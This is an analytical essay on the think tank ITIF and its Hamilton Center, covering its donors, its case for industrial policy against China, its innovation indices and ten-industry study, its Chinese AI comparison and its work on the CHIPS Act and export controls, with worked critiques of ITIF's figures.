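# ITIF, the Hamilton Center and the US–China technology contest

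## What ITIF is and why it founded the Hamilton Center, 2006–2022

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies and promotes government policy on technology. Its analysts believe that nations are competing over advanced, or technology-intensive, industries such as chips, aircraft, drugs, machinery and software, and that the United States is losing to China. ITIF founded the Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy in June 2022 to work on this subject. The Center's staff argue for industrial policy, which means government action to strengthen chosen industries through subsidy, tax, trade, procurement or research. Most American economists have long distrusted industrial policy, and ITIF disputes their view in much of its writing.

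Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. He had trained as a city and regional planner and worked at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and at the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, served as ITIF's first co-chairs. In its statement of principles, ITIF says innovation is almost always a force for good and professes "a considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes". Its case for industrial policy therefore comes from people friendly to large corporations. ITIF also claims a good deal of influence, and says one of its proposals led to a regional innovation hubs programme in the CHIPS and Science Act, the August 2022 law that put $52.7 billion into semiconductors.

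Atkinson ran ITIF for twenty years. In September 2025 ITIF (2025) announced that he would retire the following April, and on 4 May 2026 ITIF (2026) reported that Daniel Castro had taken over as president. Castro joined in 2007 and had directed ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. The web page of ITIF's *Hamilton Center on Industrial Strategy* now lists Atkinson as a senior fellow and Mina Kim, ITIF's chief economist, as the Center's director, and the economic argument she inherited is largely his.

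### Who pays for ITIF

Companies in the industries ITIF writes about provide part of its funding. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, an undated list, names donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Intel, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Infineon and the Semiconductor Industry Association. The list also includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, which develop large AI models, but not OpenAI. Boeing, SpaceX and several large drugmakers are also donors. The foundations listed include the Smith Richardson Foundation, which supported ITIF's study of Chinese innovation. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*, shows a further $100,000 in general support, awarded in November 2020.

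ITIF's donor list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show what share of the budget comes from chip or AI companies. These donors still matter, because a chipmaker gains when Washington subsidises factories and loses sales when it restricts exports to China.

In February 2017, the technology news site Gizmodo examined ITIF's funding, just after ITIF had published a report faulting journalists for pessimism about technology. Its reporter found in tax forms for 2011 to 2014 that ITIF had received $235,000 from the wireless industry's trade association, $220,000 from the cable industry's, about $199,000 from the Information Technology Industry Council and $174,000 from the Motion Picture Association of America. The reporter also noted that ITIF had attacked city-owned broadband, which the cable association opposed. An ITIF spokesperson replied that each supporter provided less than 10 percent of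 the budget and that contributors had no say in the analysis, comparing this to the way a newspaper keeps advertisers away from its newsroom.

The wireless association's contributions are consistent with the first half of that answer. They come to about $59,000 a year, less than 2 percent of the $3.4 million ITIF took in during 2015. But a cap on each donor does not limit how much donors supply together. Sixty companies giving 1.5 percent each would supply 90 percent of a budget. ITIF has sometimes taken positions that some supporters opposed. It backed the Stop Online Piracy Act, which the film industry wanted, while acknowledging that many of its other supporters disagreed. This is some evidence that ITIF is independent when its donors disagree with each other, but weaker evidence that it is independent when they all want the same thing.

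The complaint has since come from China too. In the commentary *抵抗“中国经济侵略”？* ("Resisting 'Chinese economic aggression'?"), Su Kui (2026) calls ITIF the policy voice of America's high-technology industry and names Intel, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Qualcomm and TSMC as backers. All six are on ITIF's list of supporters. Gizmodo complained more narrowly that articles quoting ITIF often omit its funding, and disclosure is still limited. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, opens with Chinese military attempts to buy NVIDIA chips, but the author note mentions corporate supporters in general and does not name NVIDIA. None of this makes ITIF's arguments wrong, but it is a reason to check the calculations behind them.

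### From "too critical to fail" to the Hamilton Center

ITIF published *The Case for a National Industrial Strategy to Counter China's Technological Rise* in April 2020, as the pandemic disrupted supply chains and Congress debated further stimulus. ITIF had complained for years about what it calls innovation mercantilism, meaning state practices such as subsidies, closed markets and forced technology transfer that win market share from foreign innovators. It now argued that resisting those practices, even successfully, would not be enough, and that Washington also had to build up the industries that were "too critical to fail".

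The paper distinguishes competitiveness from industrial strategy, two ideas that people often confuse. ITIF defines competitiveness as the strength of a country's traded sector, the industries whose output competes with foreign producers, so barber shops and grocery stores don't count. A country can be competitive by exporting natural gas and call-centre work, whereas an industrial strategy targets high-value industries critical to the economy and to security. ITIF argued that advanced traded industries matter because they supplied 60 percent of American exports, paid wages 80 percent above average, contribute to economic growth and make the country more resilient when supply chains break. It also pointed to the armed forces' reliance on commercial technology. It asked for an industrial investment bank, a fund to bring critical production back from China, and a 45 percent tax credit on business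 spending for research, training and standards-setting.

In 2020 ITIF avoided the phrase "industrial policy", which it said people used as an insult. Atkinson was less wary of the phrase by January 2022, when he published ITIF's *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips*. The title comes from a remark attributed to Michael Boskin, chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, in 1992: "Potato chips, computer chips—what's the difference?" Atkinson writes that Boskin "was supposed to have quipped" this, so the line may be apocryphal. He uses it to represent the belief that government need not care what an economy makes so long as it grows.

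He answers that a country can survive without potato chips but not without computer chips. Weapons makers buy the vast majority of their chips on the commercial market, and the Defense Department's trusted foundries supply only a fraction. If China came to dominate semiconductors, it could withhold them in a dispute or cripple American weapons production in a war.

Three of the five reasons given in 2020 concerned prosperity, but by 2022 the case rested mainly on security. The security argument is strong but narrower. It justifies having a safe supply of goods that an adversary could cut off, and a chip made in South Korea meets that need as well as one made in Arizona, provided it arrives. Atkinson accepts part of this. He rejects self-sufficiency and would not favour American firms over allied firms that produce in the United States, but he worries that China might invade Taiwan or that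 allies might give in to Chinese pressure.

He concludes that the country needs two economic policies. Banks, shops, utilities and farms would stay under ordinary market rules. For aerospace, semiconductors, biopharmaceuticals and quantum computing, officials would judge every tax, trade or antitrust decision largely by its effect on American capability in those industries.

ITIF opened the Hamilton Center on 6 June 2022 to promote this programme, with Atkinson as its first director. In the launch announcement, ITIF said that more science funding and better patent protection were important but not enough, and that policy must directly enable firms in America to lead in the chosen industries. The advisory board included Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Center's first publication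 was the Hamilton Index, ITIF's measure of countries' shares of world output in advanced industries.

The center is named after Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, who urged the government in his 1791 *Report on Manufactures* to support young industries so that the republic would not depend on Europe. ITIF holds that this "national development" tradition, not Adam Smith's laissez-faire, is the authentic American one. Atkinson also cites Thomas Jefferson, who had wanted a nation of farmers but changed his mind after the War of 1812. The parallel with Hamilton is loose, though, because Hamilton was arguing for industries the country barely had, while Atkinson mainly wants to keep established ones. Atkinson says that strategic-industry policy "almost never" means creating an industry from scratch where the United States has almost no capability.

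Critics commonly accuse such policies of "picking winners," and ITIF accepts the phrase in one sense. It thinks government should pick industries and broad categories of technology, such as semiconductors or AI, but not individual companies or narrow technologies such as the lithium-ion battery. Atkinson notes that only 4 percent of venture capital deals return at least ten times the money invested, while 65 percent lose money, so officials have little hope of identifying the best firm. He makes a large exception for firms that are the only players in a critical industry. Boeing, for example, is the only American maker of large airliners, so a policy for that industry is in practice a policy for Boeing.

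### Why lost sales can ruin an advanced industry

In ITIF's 2024 report *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries*, Atkinson explains that he doubts American firms in these industries could lose some sales to Chinese rivals and carry on, a little smaller, because their fixed costs are high. A snack company pays mostly for potatoes, oil and labour, so when it sells fewer bags it buys fewer potatoes. A company in an advanced industry spends heavily on research, design and machinery before it sells anything, and those costs stay the same however few units it sells.

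Atkinson imagines a firm with fixed costs of $400,000 and a further cost of $10,000 per unit. He gives the selling price as $14,450, but his results match only a price of $14,500, so the table uses that figure. At that price, each sale contributes $4,500 towards the fixed costs.

| Units sold | Revenue | Total cost | Profit or loss | Profit or loss if a fifth of revenue also goes to new research |
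|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | $1,087,500 | $1,150,000 | −$62,500 | −$280,000 |
| 89 | $1,290,500 | $1,290,000 | +$500 | −$257,600 |
| 100 | $1,450,000 | $1,400,000 | +$50,000 | −$240,000 |
| 250 | $3,625,000 | $2,900,000 | +$725,000 | $0 |

The firm breaks even at 89 units. (Atkinson says 88, but at 88 it still loses $4,000.) If sales drop from 100 units to 75, a profit of $50,000 becomes a loss of $62,500, because the average cost of a unit rises from $14,000 to $15,333 and exceeds the selling price. The last column adds Atkinson's condition that the firm must spend 20 percent of revenue on research to keep up, which raises the break-even point to 250 units. A firm that falls short cuts research, its next product is worse, and it sells even less. Atkinson calls this a "death spiral". The opposite happens to the rival that took the sales, because each extra unit lowers its average cost. His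 examples of the spiral are the telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel, and the American solar panel industry.

The mechanism is sound, and if anything the example understates it by holding the price constant. If a subsidised competitor forced the price down by 5 percent, break-even would rise from 89 units to 106. But the numbers are invented, and once the research condition applies, even the firm that sells 100 units loses $240,000, so the company that looked healthy in the first comparison would fail too. The damage would also be the same if a Japanese or Californian rival took the 25 sales. To single out Chinese competition, Atkinson needs a further argument, either unfair subsidy or security.

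He also makes the broader claim that advanced industry is win-lose between countries. He grants that a Chinese cure for cancer would benefit Americans, but argues that the market for advanced goods is "largely fixed as a share of global GDP." His evidence is that ten advanced industries made up 11.9 percent of world output in 1995 and 11.8 percent in 2020. He reasons that when China sells more, other countries must have less of the market.

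When China gains share in these industries, other countries' combined share must fall, but their output need not. The ten industries produced about $10.1 trillion in 2020. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year for a decade and the industries keep the same share of it, they will produce about $13.6 trillion. A country whose share of that output fell from 20 percent to 16 percent would still produce more, $2.17 trillion instead of $2.02 trillion. It would have to lose more than a quarter of its share before its output fell. Atkinson partly concedes this when he writes that Chinese gains mean less market share for others and "potentially fewer actual sales". He was less careful at the Center's launch in 2022, when he compared trade in these industries to a tug-of-war. ITIF made a similar mistake in its 2020 paper when it reported that real manufacturing value added "declined 13 percent"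 between 2007 and 2019. The underlying figures are shares of GDP, which fell from 13.2 percent to 11.5 percent while the economy grew.

Atkinson's evidence is stronger where other countries' output fell. Between 2017 and 2020, Germany's machinery output dropped by $16.4 billion and Japan's by $14 billion, while China's rose by $69.4 billion. In computers and electronics, South Korea lost $18 billion and China gained $64.7 billion. These are large losses, though he selected the steepest declines, measured them in nominal terms, and ended the period in the first year of the pandemic. They are also much smaller than China's gains. In basic metals, the two countries he lists, Japan and Turkey, together lost $22.5 billion, while China gained $86.4 billion. Smaller losses in other countries may account for some of the difference, but much of China's growth probably did not reduce output elsewhere.

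Share could still matter for its own sake. Military rivals care about relative strength. And if the cost of developing each new generation of product rises with the world market, a firm whose sales grow while its share shrinks may no longer be able to afford the next one. The second reason would be the fixed-cost argument again, applied industry by industry, and the steady 12 percent does not strengthen it.

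### The free-trade objection

The economists Atkinson argues against start from comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory that each country does best by making the goods that require it to give up the least production of other goods, and buying the rest. On this view, cheap Chinese chips are good for American buyers. If Beijing subsidises them, Chinese taxpayers are covering part of the price, and American workers and capital can move to something they do better, such as software, finance or higher education. They also think a government that interferes will probably choose badly, because it has less information than the market and is subject to lobbying.

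Atkinson's most directly quoted critics are Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank that favours open trade. In a 2021 review of fifty years of American industrial policy, they defined such policy as "government intervention against market forces to promote a favored firm or industry". By Atkinson's account, the Peterson Institute's examples of failure include Solyndra, a solar company that collapsed after receiving a federal loan, and solar tax credits that never made American panel makers competitive. He also argues against *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), in which Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied federal technology projects that went wrong.

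ITIF replies that government should take risks private investors avoid, so some projects can be expected to fail. It also says that Cohen and Noll examined selected failures, not a random sample. Atkinson points out that the Peterson Institute itself put losses in the loan programme behind Solyndra at under 3 percent. He adds that the solar credits were hardly industrial policy, since buyers could claim them on imported panels too.

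The complaint about sampling is fair, and it applies equally to anyone's list of successes. The loan figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures whether borrowers repaid, not whether the loans created an industry that would not otherwise exist. On the solar credits, a free-trader could answer that badly designed programmes are what one should expect from governments. Atkinson also charges that virtually all such critiques come from people committed to finding failure, which is awkward because ITIF's donors could expose it to a similar charge of bias.

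The two sides are closer on comparative advantage than their tone suggests. Atkinson would leave most of the economy to it, but he objects that the theory assumes sellers will always be willing to sell and puts no value on security. His fixed-cost example raises another objection. Ricardo's theory takes each country's costs as given, but where fixed costs are high, the biggest seller becomes the cheapest, so a subsidy can create an advantage. Economists know this well. Paul Krugman, whom Atkinson names among those who deny that nations compete economically, won a Nobel prize for work that included models of trade with such economies of scale.

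Whether officials can pick the right industries and refuse the others remains in dispute. Atkinson admits that once government may call an industry strategic, every industry will ask for that label, even brewing. He answers that professionals have run programmes such as Manufacturing USA without political interference, and that sceptical economists should help with the design. He considers an industry strategic if it is traded and if lost production would be slow and technically difficult to restore, which includes semiconductors but not beer. Cars are a harder case. In 2020 ITIF conceded that they were not directly related to defence but counted them as strategic anyway because the industry supports the country's engineers and suppliers, an argument lobbyists could make for many other industries.

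## Measuring how innovative China is, 2019–2024

ITIF's case for industrial policy would be much weaker if Chinese companies could only copy, because American firms could then stay ahead by inventing new products. *Is China Catching Up to the United States in Innovation?* (Atkinson and Caleb Foote, 2019) therefore compared the two countries on 36 indicators of scientific and technological progress over about a decade. Atkinson and Foote feared that China would follow "Asian tigers" such as South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies began by copying, learned to innovate, and then took sales from leading American and European companies.

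ITIF averaged the 36 indicators and reported that China had cut the gap "by a factor of 1.5". Between 2008 and 2018, Chinese applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets applicants seek protection in many countries at once, rose from 10 to 81 percent of the American number. China's weighted score in a world ranking of universities rose from 9.5 to 28 percent of the American score. The largest change was in supercomputers, where China went from 5 to 208 percent of the American level.

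That last figure had fallen by 2024, when ITIF counted 80 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers in China and 171 in the United States, which puts China back at 47 percent of the US total. China can probably still build them, but ITIF thinks the Chinese government now hides its best machines. If so, the ranking partly reflects what each country chooses to disclose. An average of supercomputers, patents and universities is also hard to interpret. Atkinson and Foote acknowledged that a thorough answer on China's capabilities was "beyond the scope of this report".

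### Output in ten industries

The Hamilton Index avoids that averaging problem because it measures only value added, an industry's sales minus the materials and services it buys from others. If a factory in China assembles a phone from Korean and Taiwanese parts, only the work done in China counts towards China's share. ITIF takes the figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The table shows the leading producer in each industry in 2020, from ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2023* (2023), and in 2022, from *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026).

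| Industry | World output, 2020 ($ billion) | Leader's share, 2020 | Leader's share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and information services | 1,900 | US 36.4% | US 36.1% |
| Computers and electronics | 1,317 | China 26.8% | China 24.9% |
| Chemicals | 1,146 | China 29.1% | China 28.2% |
| Machinery and equipment | 1,135 | China 32.0% | China 33.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1,093 | China 24.3% | China 25.3% |
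| Basic metals | 976 | China 45.6% | China 42.1% |
| Fabricated metals | 846 | China 25.6% | China 26.7% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 696 | US 28.4% | US 28.5% |
| Electrical equipment | 602 | China 36.1% | China 38.5% |
| Other transport (aircraft, ships, trains) | 386 | US 34.5% | US 38.5% |
| All ten | 10,097 | China 25.3% | China 24.9% |

Large countries produce more, so ITIF also calculates a "location quotient", a country's share of world output in an industry divided by its share of the world economy. A quotient below 1 means the industry is smaller than expected for the size of the country's economy. In 2020 the United States made 14.01 percent of the world's motor vehicles by value added and had 24.71 percent of the world economy, which gives 0.57. For all ten industries together, the United States scored 0.87 and China 1.47.

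ITIF calls the American score a failure and rejects the excuse that big economies naturally score low, noting that the correlation between GDP and the location quotient across countries is slightly positive, at 0.12. This weak correlation is enough to rebut the excuse, but not to support ITIF's further suggestion that the American score should be above average.

The title of the 2026 edition says that China's dominance "is growing", but China's total share is lower than in the previous edition, at 24.9 percent compared with 25.3. The two figures may not be comparable, because the historical data seem to have changed. ITIF's estimate of the ten industries' share of the world economy in 1995 was previously 11.9 percent and is now 11.6 percent. In the new data, China's output grew by just over 26 percent between 2018 and 2022, and the rest of the world's grew by 15.6 percent. That implies that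 China's share rose from about 23.3 to 24.9 percent, which is slower growth than the title suggests.

The index has a more basic weakness as a measure of innovation. A dollar of value added in an aluminium smelter counts as much as a dollar in a jet engine plant, and China's largest lead is in basic metals. Without the two metals industries, China's share in 2020 falls from 25.3 to 22.9 percent. The index also counts the output of foreign-owned factories in China as China's. It is a reasonable guide to where production happens, which matters for supply in a war, but a country can score well by cheaply making products invented elsewhere.

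### Ahead in total, behind for its size

Ian Clay and Atkinson returned to a broad comparison in ITIF's *Wake Up, America* (2023). This time they sorted 22 indicators into inputs such as research spending and science degrees, outputs such as papers and patents, and outcomes such as production, exports and broadband subscriptions. Outcomes carried half the weight, and inputs and outputs a quarter each. They built two indices in which the American level is always 100. China rose from 77.8 in 2010 to 139.2 in 2020 on total quantities, and from 57.6 to 75 on quantities adjusted for country size.

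China can therefore be "overtaking" the United States and still be a quarter behind, mainly because it has about 4.3 times as many people. If China published a third as many papers per person as the United States, it would score 33 on that measure but 143 on total papers.

Some of the adjusted indicators are divided by GDP instead, which can raise China's figure relative to America's. China's total research spending in 2020 was 49 percent of America's, but as a share of GDP it was 2.4 percent against 3.5, or about 69 percent of the American level. The score of 75 combines both kinds of adjustment, so it doesn't mean that a typical Chinese firm is three-quarters as innovative as an American one.

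Clay and Atkinson argue that in a conflict between the two countries the total is what counts. This is plausible, since an army or an export market faces all of China's engineers and not the average one. But the size of the Chinese lead depends heavily on what goes into the total:

- Production and exports in advanced industries make up 39 percent of the index, so much of it measures the same thing as the Hamilton Index.
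- Scientific papers count equally whether or not anyone cites them. In its press release, *China Is Overtaking the United States in Innovation Capacity*, ITIF acknowledged that Chinese research was still less influential than American research in every field except mathematics and statistics.
- Patents add about 30 of the 139 points. IPWatchdog's *ITIF Report* (2023), an article on a patent news site, opens with the figure responsible, which is that Chinese entities were receiving nearly five times as many international patent families (groups of patents on one invention) as American ones.

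Clay and Atkinson concede that Chinese patent numbers mostly reflect government incentives to file, including cash bonuses, tax cuts and help with residence permits. On a stricter measure, applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, Chinese applicants filed only 19 percent more than Americans in 2021. If that ratio replaced the fivefold one, the total index would fall from 139 to about 116, and China's lead would shrink by more than half.

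The study also forecasts that China will pass the American level by 2035 if its adjusted score, which rose by 17.4 points in ten years, keeps rising at that pace. The forecast is a straight line through two points, and where data for 2010 or 2020 were missing, Clay and Atkinson had already filled them in by extending the trend of the five nearest years. They acknowledged that China's productivity figures give a reason for doubt. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital can't explain, fell by 0.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 on one widely used dataset. The World Bank estimated a gain of 0.7 percent a year from 2009 to 2018, still far below the 3 percent of the previous decade. If China was learning to innovate so quickly, one would expect productivity growth to reflect it at least somewhat, although Atkinson answers that a country can have excellent exporters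 and an inefficient domestic economy, as Japan does.

### The ten-industry study of 2024

By 2024 Atkinson had decided that indicators such as patents and research spending were "inadequate to truly measure innovation". He wanted to know whether Chinese companies could bring new products to market early, and counted a product as leading-edge if it appeared no more than a year after a similar one elsewhere. In September ITIF (2024) announced the results of a 20-month investigation of ten industries.

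The researchers collected data on papers, patents and talent, but relied mainly on company studies and on interviews and roundtables with experts, who spoke anonymously. For the company studies, they started from the European Union's list of the world's 2,500 largest spenders on research, which included 679 Chinese firms, and picked 44. Chinese-speaking researchers read annual reports and investment analysts' notes, and ITIF's experts scored each firm from 1 (a pure copier) to 10 (ahead of the world). The average was 6, which ITIF describes as perhaps two years behind, with some original innovation. China National Nuclear Power scored highest with 9, followed by the drone maker DJI with 8.75.

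For the ten industries, ITIF reached these verdicts:

| Position against world leaders | Industries | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Nuclear power | Rapid |
| Level | Electric vehicles and batteries | Rapid |
| Near the lead | Robotics, displays, AI | Rapid |
| Near the lead | Quantum technology | Modest |
| Behind | Chemicals, machine tools, biopharmaceuticals | Rapid |
| Behind | Semiconductors | Modest |

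ITIF's verdict on robotics relied heavily on judgement. China installed more industrial robots in 2023 than the rest of the world combined, and one expert told ITIF that many Chinese robots are 80 percent as good as the best foreign ones and much cheaper. But in 2019, 71 percent of the new robots in China came from abroad. Chinese firms held only a quarter of the market for one of the key gears, and they lagged in software, which accounts for about 80 percent of a modern robot's value. Another expert said the Japanese company Fanuc had found its own foundry mark on a Chinese competitor's machine. ITIF rated China "near" the world's best, but the same evidence could support "behind". The leaders in robotics are German, Japanese and Swiss, and ITIF calls the United States an "also-ran" in robot production, so China could be behind the leaders and still ahead of the United States.

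This study comes much closer to the right question than the earlier ones, but it also has problems. ITIF says it chose the 44 companies "mostly at random", yet it deliberately included at least two for each of 11 industry studies (it published verdicts on ten), which accounts for about half the sample. Two prominent firms can show that an industry contains innovators, but not how common they are. ITIF also scored only Chinese companies. Most large companies anywhere are probably some way behind the leader in their field, so without comparable scores for American, German or Japanese firms, nobody can tell whether an average of 6 is low. ITIF mostly avoided interviewing experts in China, partly because of official restrictions and partly because it doubted they would be objective. That may have reduced boasting, but it also excluded the people with the most direct knowledge.

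ITIF's background data on research spending are also hard to compare across studies. Its 2023 study put China's spending at 49 percent of America's in 2020, and its 2024 study put it at 88 percent in 2022. This rise overstates how much China caught up, because the earlier figure converts yuan at market exchange rates, while the later one is in line with OECD figures that adjust for lower prices in China. That adjustment suits engineers' salaries better than imported laboratory equipment, so the true ratio is probably somewhere between what the two methods give.

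ITIF concluded that Chinese firms would likely equal or surpass Western ones "within a decade or so". It argued that because it had found the same dynamics in every industry it examined, the results would hold for virtually all of China's globally traded industries. But its own table shows only modest progress in semiconductors and quantum technology. ITIF also picked the industries for their importance to national power, which makes them likely targets for Beijing's help, so one would expect them to progress faster than others.

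### The AI study and its forecast

Hodan Omaar of ITIF's Center for Data Innovation wrote the AI part of the investigation, *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, in August 2024. She found that the United States was well ahead in turning research into products. American organisations produced 61 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with 15 from Chinese organisations. From 2014 to 2024, investors put an estimated $605 billion into American AI companies and $86 billion into Chinese ones.

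The investment figures overstate the difference in funding because they leave out much of what the Chinese state spends. Omaar cites research that found Chinese government venture funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This can't simply be added to the $86 billion, because the two sources evidently define an AI firm differently: the research covers 9,623 firms, while Omaar's investment table counts only 1,944 Chinese AI companies. Still, the state funding is large enough to make the seven-to-one ratio doubtful.

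The countries were closer in research. Each published about 12,000 papers on generative AI in 2023, although only one Chinese institution was among the ten most cited. Chinese organisations filed about four times as many AI patents as US organisations in 2022, but only 4 percent of the patents first filed in China were also filed in another country, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States. The share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 11 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2022.

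Omaar also examined two start-ups, both with roots at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhipu AI had designed a language model that predicts missing passages from the text on both sides, whereas OpenAI's GPT models predict each word from the words before it. Moonshot AI specialised in long documents, and said in March 2024 that its chatbot could take in 2 million Chinese characters at once. These examples are good evidence against the claim that Chinese AI companies only copy, but weaker evidence about who is ahead.

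Omaar used SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language test of language models that covers comprehension, reasoning, calculation, coding, role-play and safety. In April 2024 the best American model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 79 and the best Chinese ones scored 73. In June OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81 and Alibaba's Qwen2 scored 77, which narrowed the gap from six points to four. Qwen2 tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic.

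A Chinese-language test shows which models would serve Chinese users well, and it is fair in that every model answers in the same language. As a measure of general ability, it probably favors Chinese developers, who have more reason to train on Chinese text and tune their models for Chinese users. American models still came first, which suggests that their lead in other languages was larger. A gap in points cannot be converted into time, since four points might represent three months of work or two years. A change of two points in two months, with new models on both sides, is too small to establish a trend.

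From this and the other evidence, ITIF concluded that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with the United States in AI, or even overtook it. The forecast has no date, so it cannot be proved wrong, but it had not come true by May 2026, when ITIF wrote of "the United States' continued dominance in AI through 2026" and thought American leadership in IT services would probably last several more years. ITIF was judging the industry as a whole, and Chinese models could be close behind on technical tests while American companies still earned most of the money. Measuring that gap would require giving the best models from both countries the same tasks, in several languages, at regular intervals.

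### Independent evidence on innovation and subsidies

In both 2023 and 2024, ITIF quoted Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, as an example of a serious sceptic. In 2017 Kennedy had called China a "fat tech dragon" that consumed huge resources and produced little innovation. In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) is much closer to ITIF's position. He describes the rise in China's scientific and technical output as "meteoric" and notes that China climbed from 43rd place in 2010 to 10th in 2025 in the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking in which the United States is third.

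The Smith Richardson Foundation was the main funder of Kennedy's work and also supported ITIF's, so the two studies are not fully independent. But Kennedy used different methods, including years of interviews and factory visits in China, and asked a different question. ITIF was funded to investigate "Can China innovate?", and a handful of good companies is enough to answer yes. Kennedy asked where China succeeds, where it fails, and how that affects its power. He reached a more mixed conclusion, which is some reassurance that the foundation did not dictate ITIF's.

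Kennedy thinks Chinese success varies by industry and will probably continue to. Chinese firms have succeeded in electric vehicles and pharmaceuticals, though of the two they have disrupted the world industry only in electric vehicles. They have made little headway in commercial aircraft. He also considers China's effort in advanced semiconductors a failure so far, but thinks the money behind it may still distort the world market. He and ITIF largely agree about electric vehicles and chips but disagree about the future. ITIF expects Chinese firms to catch up in most of these industries, while Kennedy thinks the unevenness comes from lasting features of China's economy, including favoured state companies, wasteful banks and poor rural schools.

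His example of a persistent failure is the ballpoint pen tip. In 2015 China's premier complained that the country still had to import pen tips, and the government gave producers more than $20 million to fix this. A state steel company announced success two years later, but imports were still growing in 2023.

Royalties give a better idea of what Chinese inventions are worth to foreigners than patent counts do. Chinese companies' income from licensing technology abroad rose from $1.1 billion in 2015 to $10.1 billion in 2024, while American income rose from $111.2 billion to $169.5 billion. China's income grew far faster, but the gap widened by almost $50 billion. Royalties understate what a firm like the carmaker BYD can do, because they lag behind invention by years and a company earns none from patents it uses only in its own products.

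Kennedy also gathers estimates of what China spends on industrial policy. An earlier CSIS study put the total at almost $250 billion in 2019, or 1.73 percent of GDP, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure rose to 4.9 percent with looser assumptions and more items, such as government purchasing. The International Monetary Fund later estimated 4.0 to 5.5 percent for 2011 to 2023, more than three times what the European Union spent. The range is wide because researchers have to estimate the value of cheap loans, land and contracts, which make up much of the support. Even the lowest estimate supports ITIF's complaint that Chinese firms compete with unusual state backing.

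It is less clear whether the money makes those firms better. Kennedy finds that productivity gains now contribute almost nothing to China's growth. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022), Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li looked for effects on individual companies from the plan Beijing announced in 2015 to lead in ten advanced sectors. Listed Chinese firms received more innovation subsidies after the plan began, but Branstetter and Li found little statistical evidence that the plan had raised the firms' productivity or patenting. Their study was early and could have missed effects on unlisted companies or effects that took longer to appear.

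The finding has mixed implications for ITIF. It weakens the claim that Chinese industrial policy is an effective model that the United States should learn from, but it does much less to ease the fear of lost sales. A subsidised company can undercut a rival with high fixed costs without being productive, as long as it can keep selling below cost for longer than the rival can afford to.

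## Semiconductors: the CHIPS Act and export controls, 2020–2026

In February 2021 Stephen Ezell, ITIF's vice president for global innovation policy, applied the argument about lost sales to computer chips. In ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* he claimed that subsidised Chinese chipmakers were taking business from better foreign firms and slowing progress for everyone. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Chip companies pay for each generation with the profits from the last, and a factory for what were then the most advanced chips cost about $20 billion. American chip firms spent 17.4 percent of their sales on research in 2018 and Chinese firms 8.4 percent, so Ezell reasoned that every sale the Chinese firms won left less money for research worldwide. South Korean firms spent only 7.3 percent, though, so by this reasoning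 a sale lost to Korea would do even more harm. (Ezell notes that the Korean figure covers all of Samsung and is probably too low for chips alone.)

He estimated that without Chinese policies, about 5,100 more US semiconductor patents would have been issued in 2019, when about 19,500 were issued. He found that non-Chinese firms produced four times as many patents per dollar of sales as Chinese firms, and assumed that without unfair help Chinese firms would have a third of their actual market share.

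These inputs don't seem to produce his answer. Ezell puts the Chinese share of world chip revenue in 2019 at 7.2 percent. Cutting that to 2.4 percent would move 4.8 percent of world sales to firms that patent four times as much, raising total patents by 3.8 percent, or about 740. Removing Chinese firms from the market would add only about 1,100. The increase would reach 5,100 only if Chinese firms started with about 38 percent of the market. Ezell may have used a broader measure, such as production in China by firms of any nationality, but he puts that at 31 percent in 2016, which gives about 3,900.

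### What ITIF wanted from the CHIPS Act

Congress had included chip incentives in a defence bill at the end of 2020, but still had to fund them. Ezell asked for the full amount, which then meant $10 billion in matching grants for factories, $7 billion over five years for research and a 40 percent tax credit for equipment and buildings. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided more for grants ($39 billion) and research ($11 billion), but set the tax credit at 25 percent.

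ITIF justified the subsidy by noting that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021. But Ezell himself attributed the decline up to 2020 largely to Western companies moving production abroad and to the rise of Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips that other companies design. The grants therefore make more sense as insurance against a war over Taiwan than as an answer to Chinese subsidies.

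ITIF celebrated the bill's passage in *Three Cheers for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022!* (2022), but said it would have preferred a separate national agency for advanced industry, with a budget similar to the National Science Foundation's, instead of the new technology directorate that Congress created inside the foundation. It also wanted at least $5 billion a year for drug factories. ITIF thought the law had passed because people saw chips as a security issue, and that most policymakers still feared "real industrial policy".

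The government then paid the money out slowly. By August 2025, ITIF complained in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025) that the Biden administration had awarded well over 90 percent of the grants but paid out only $4.3 billion. ITIF partly blamed conditions unrelated to chips, such as plans for childcare and affordable housing.

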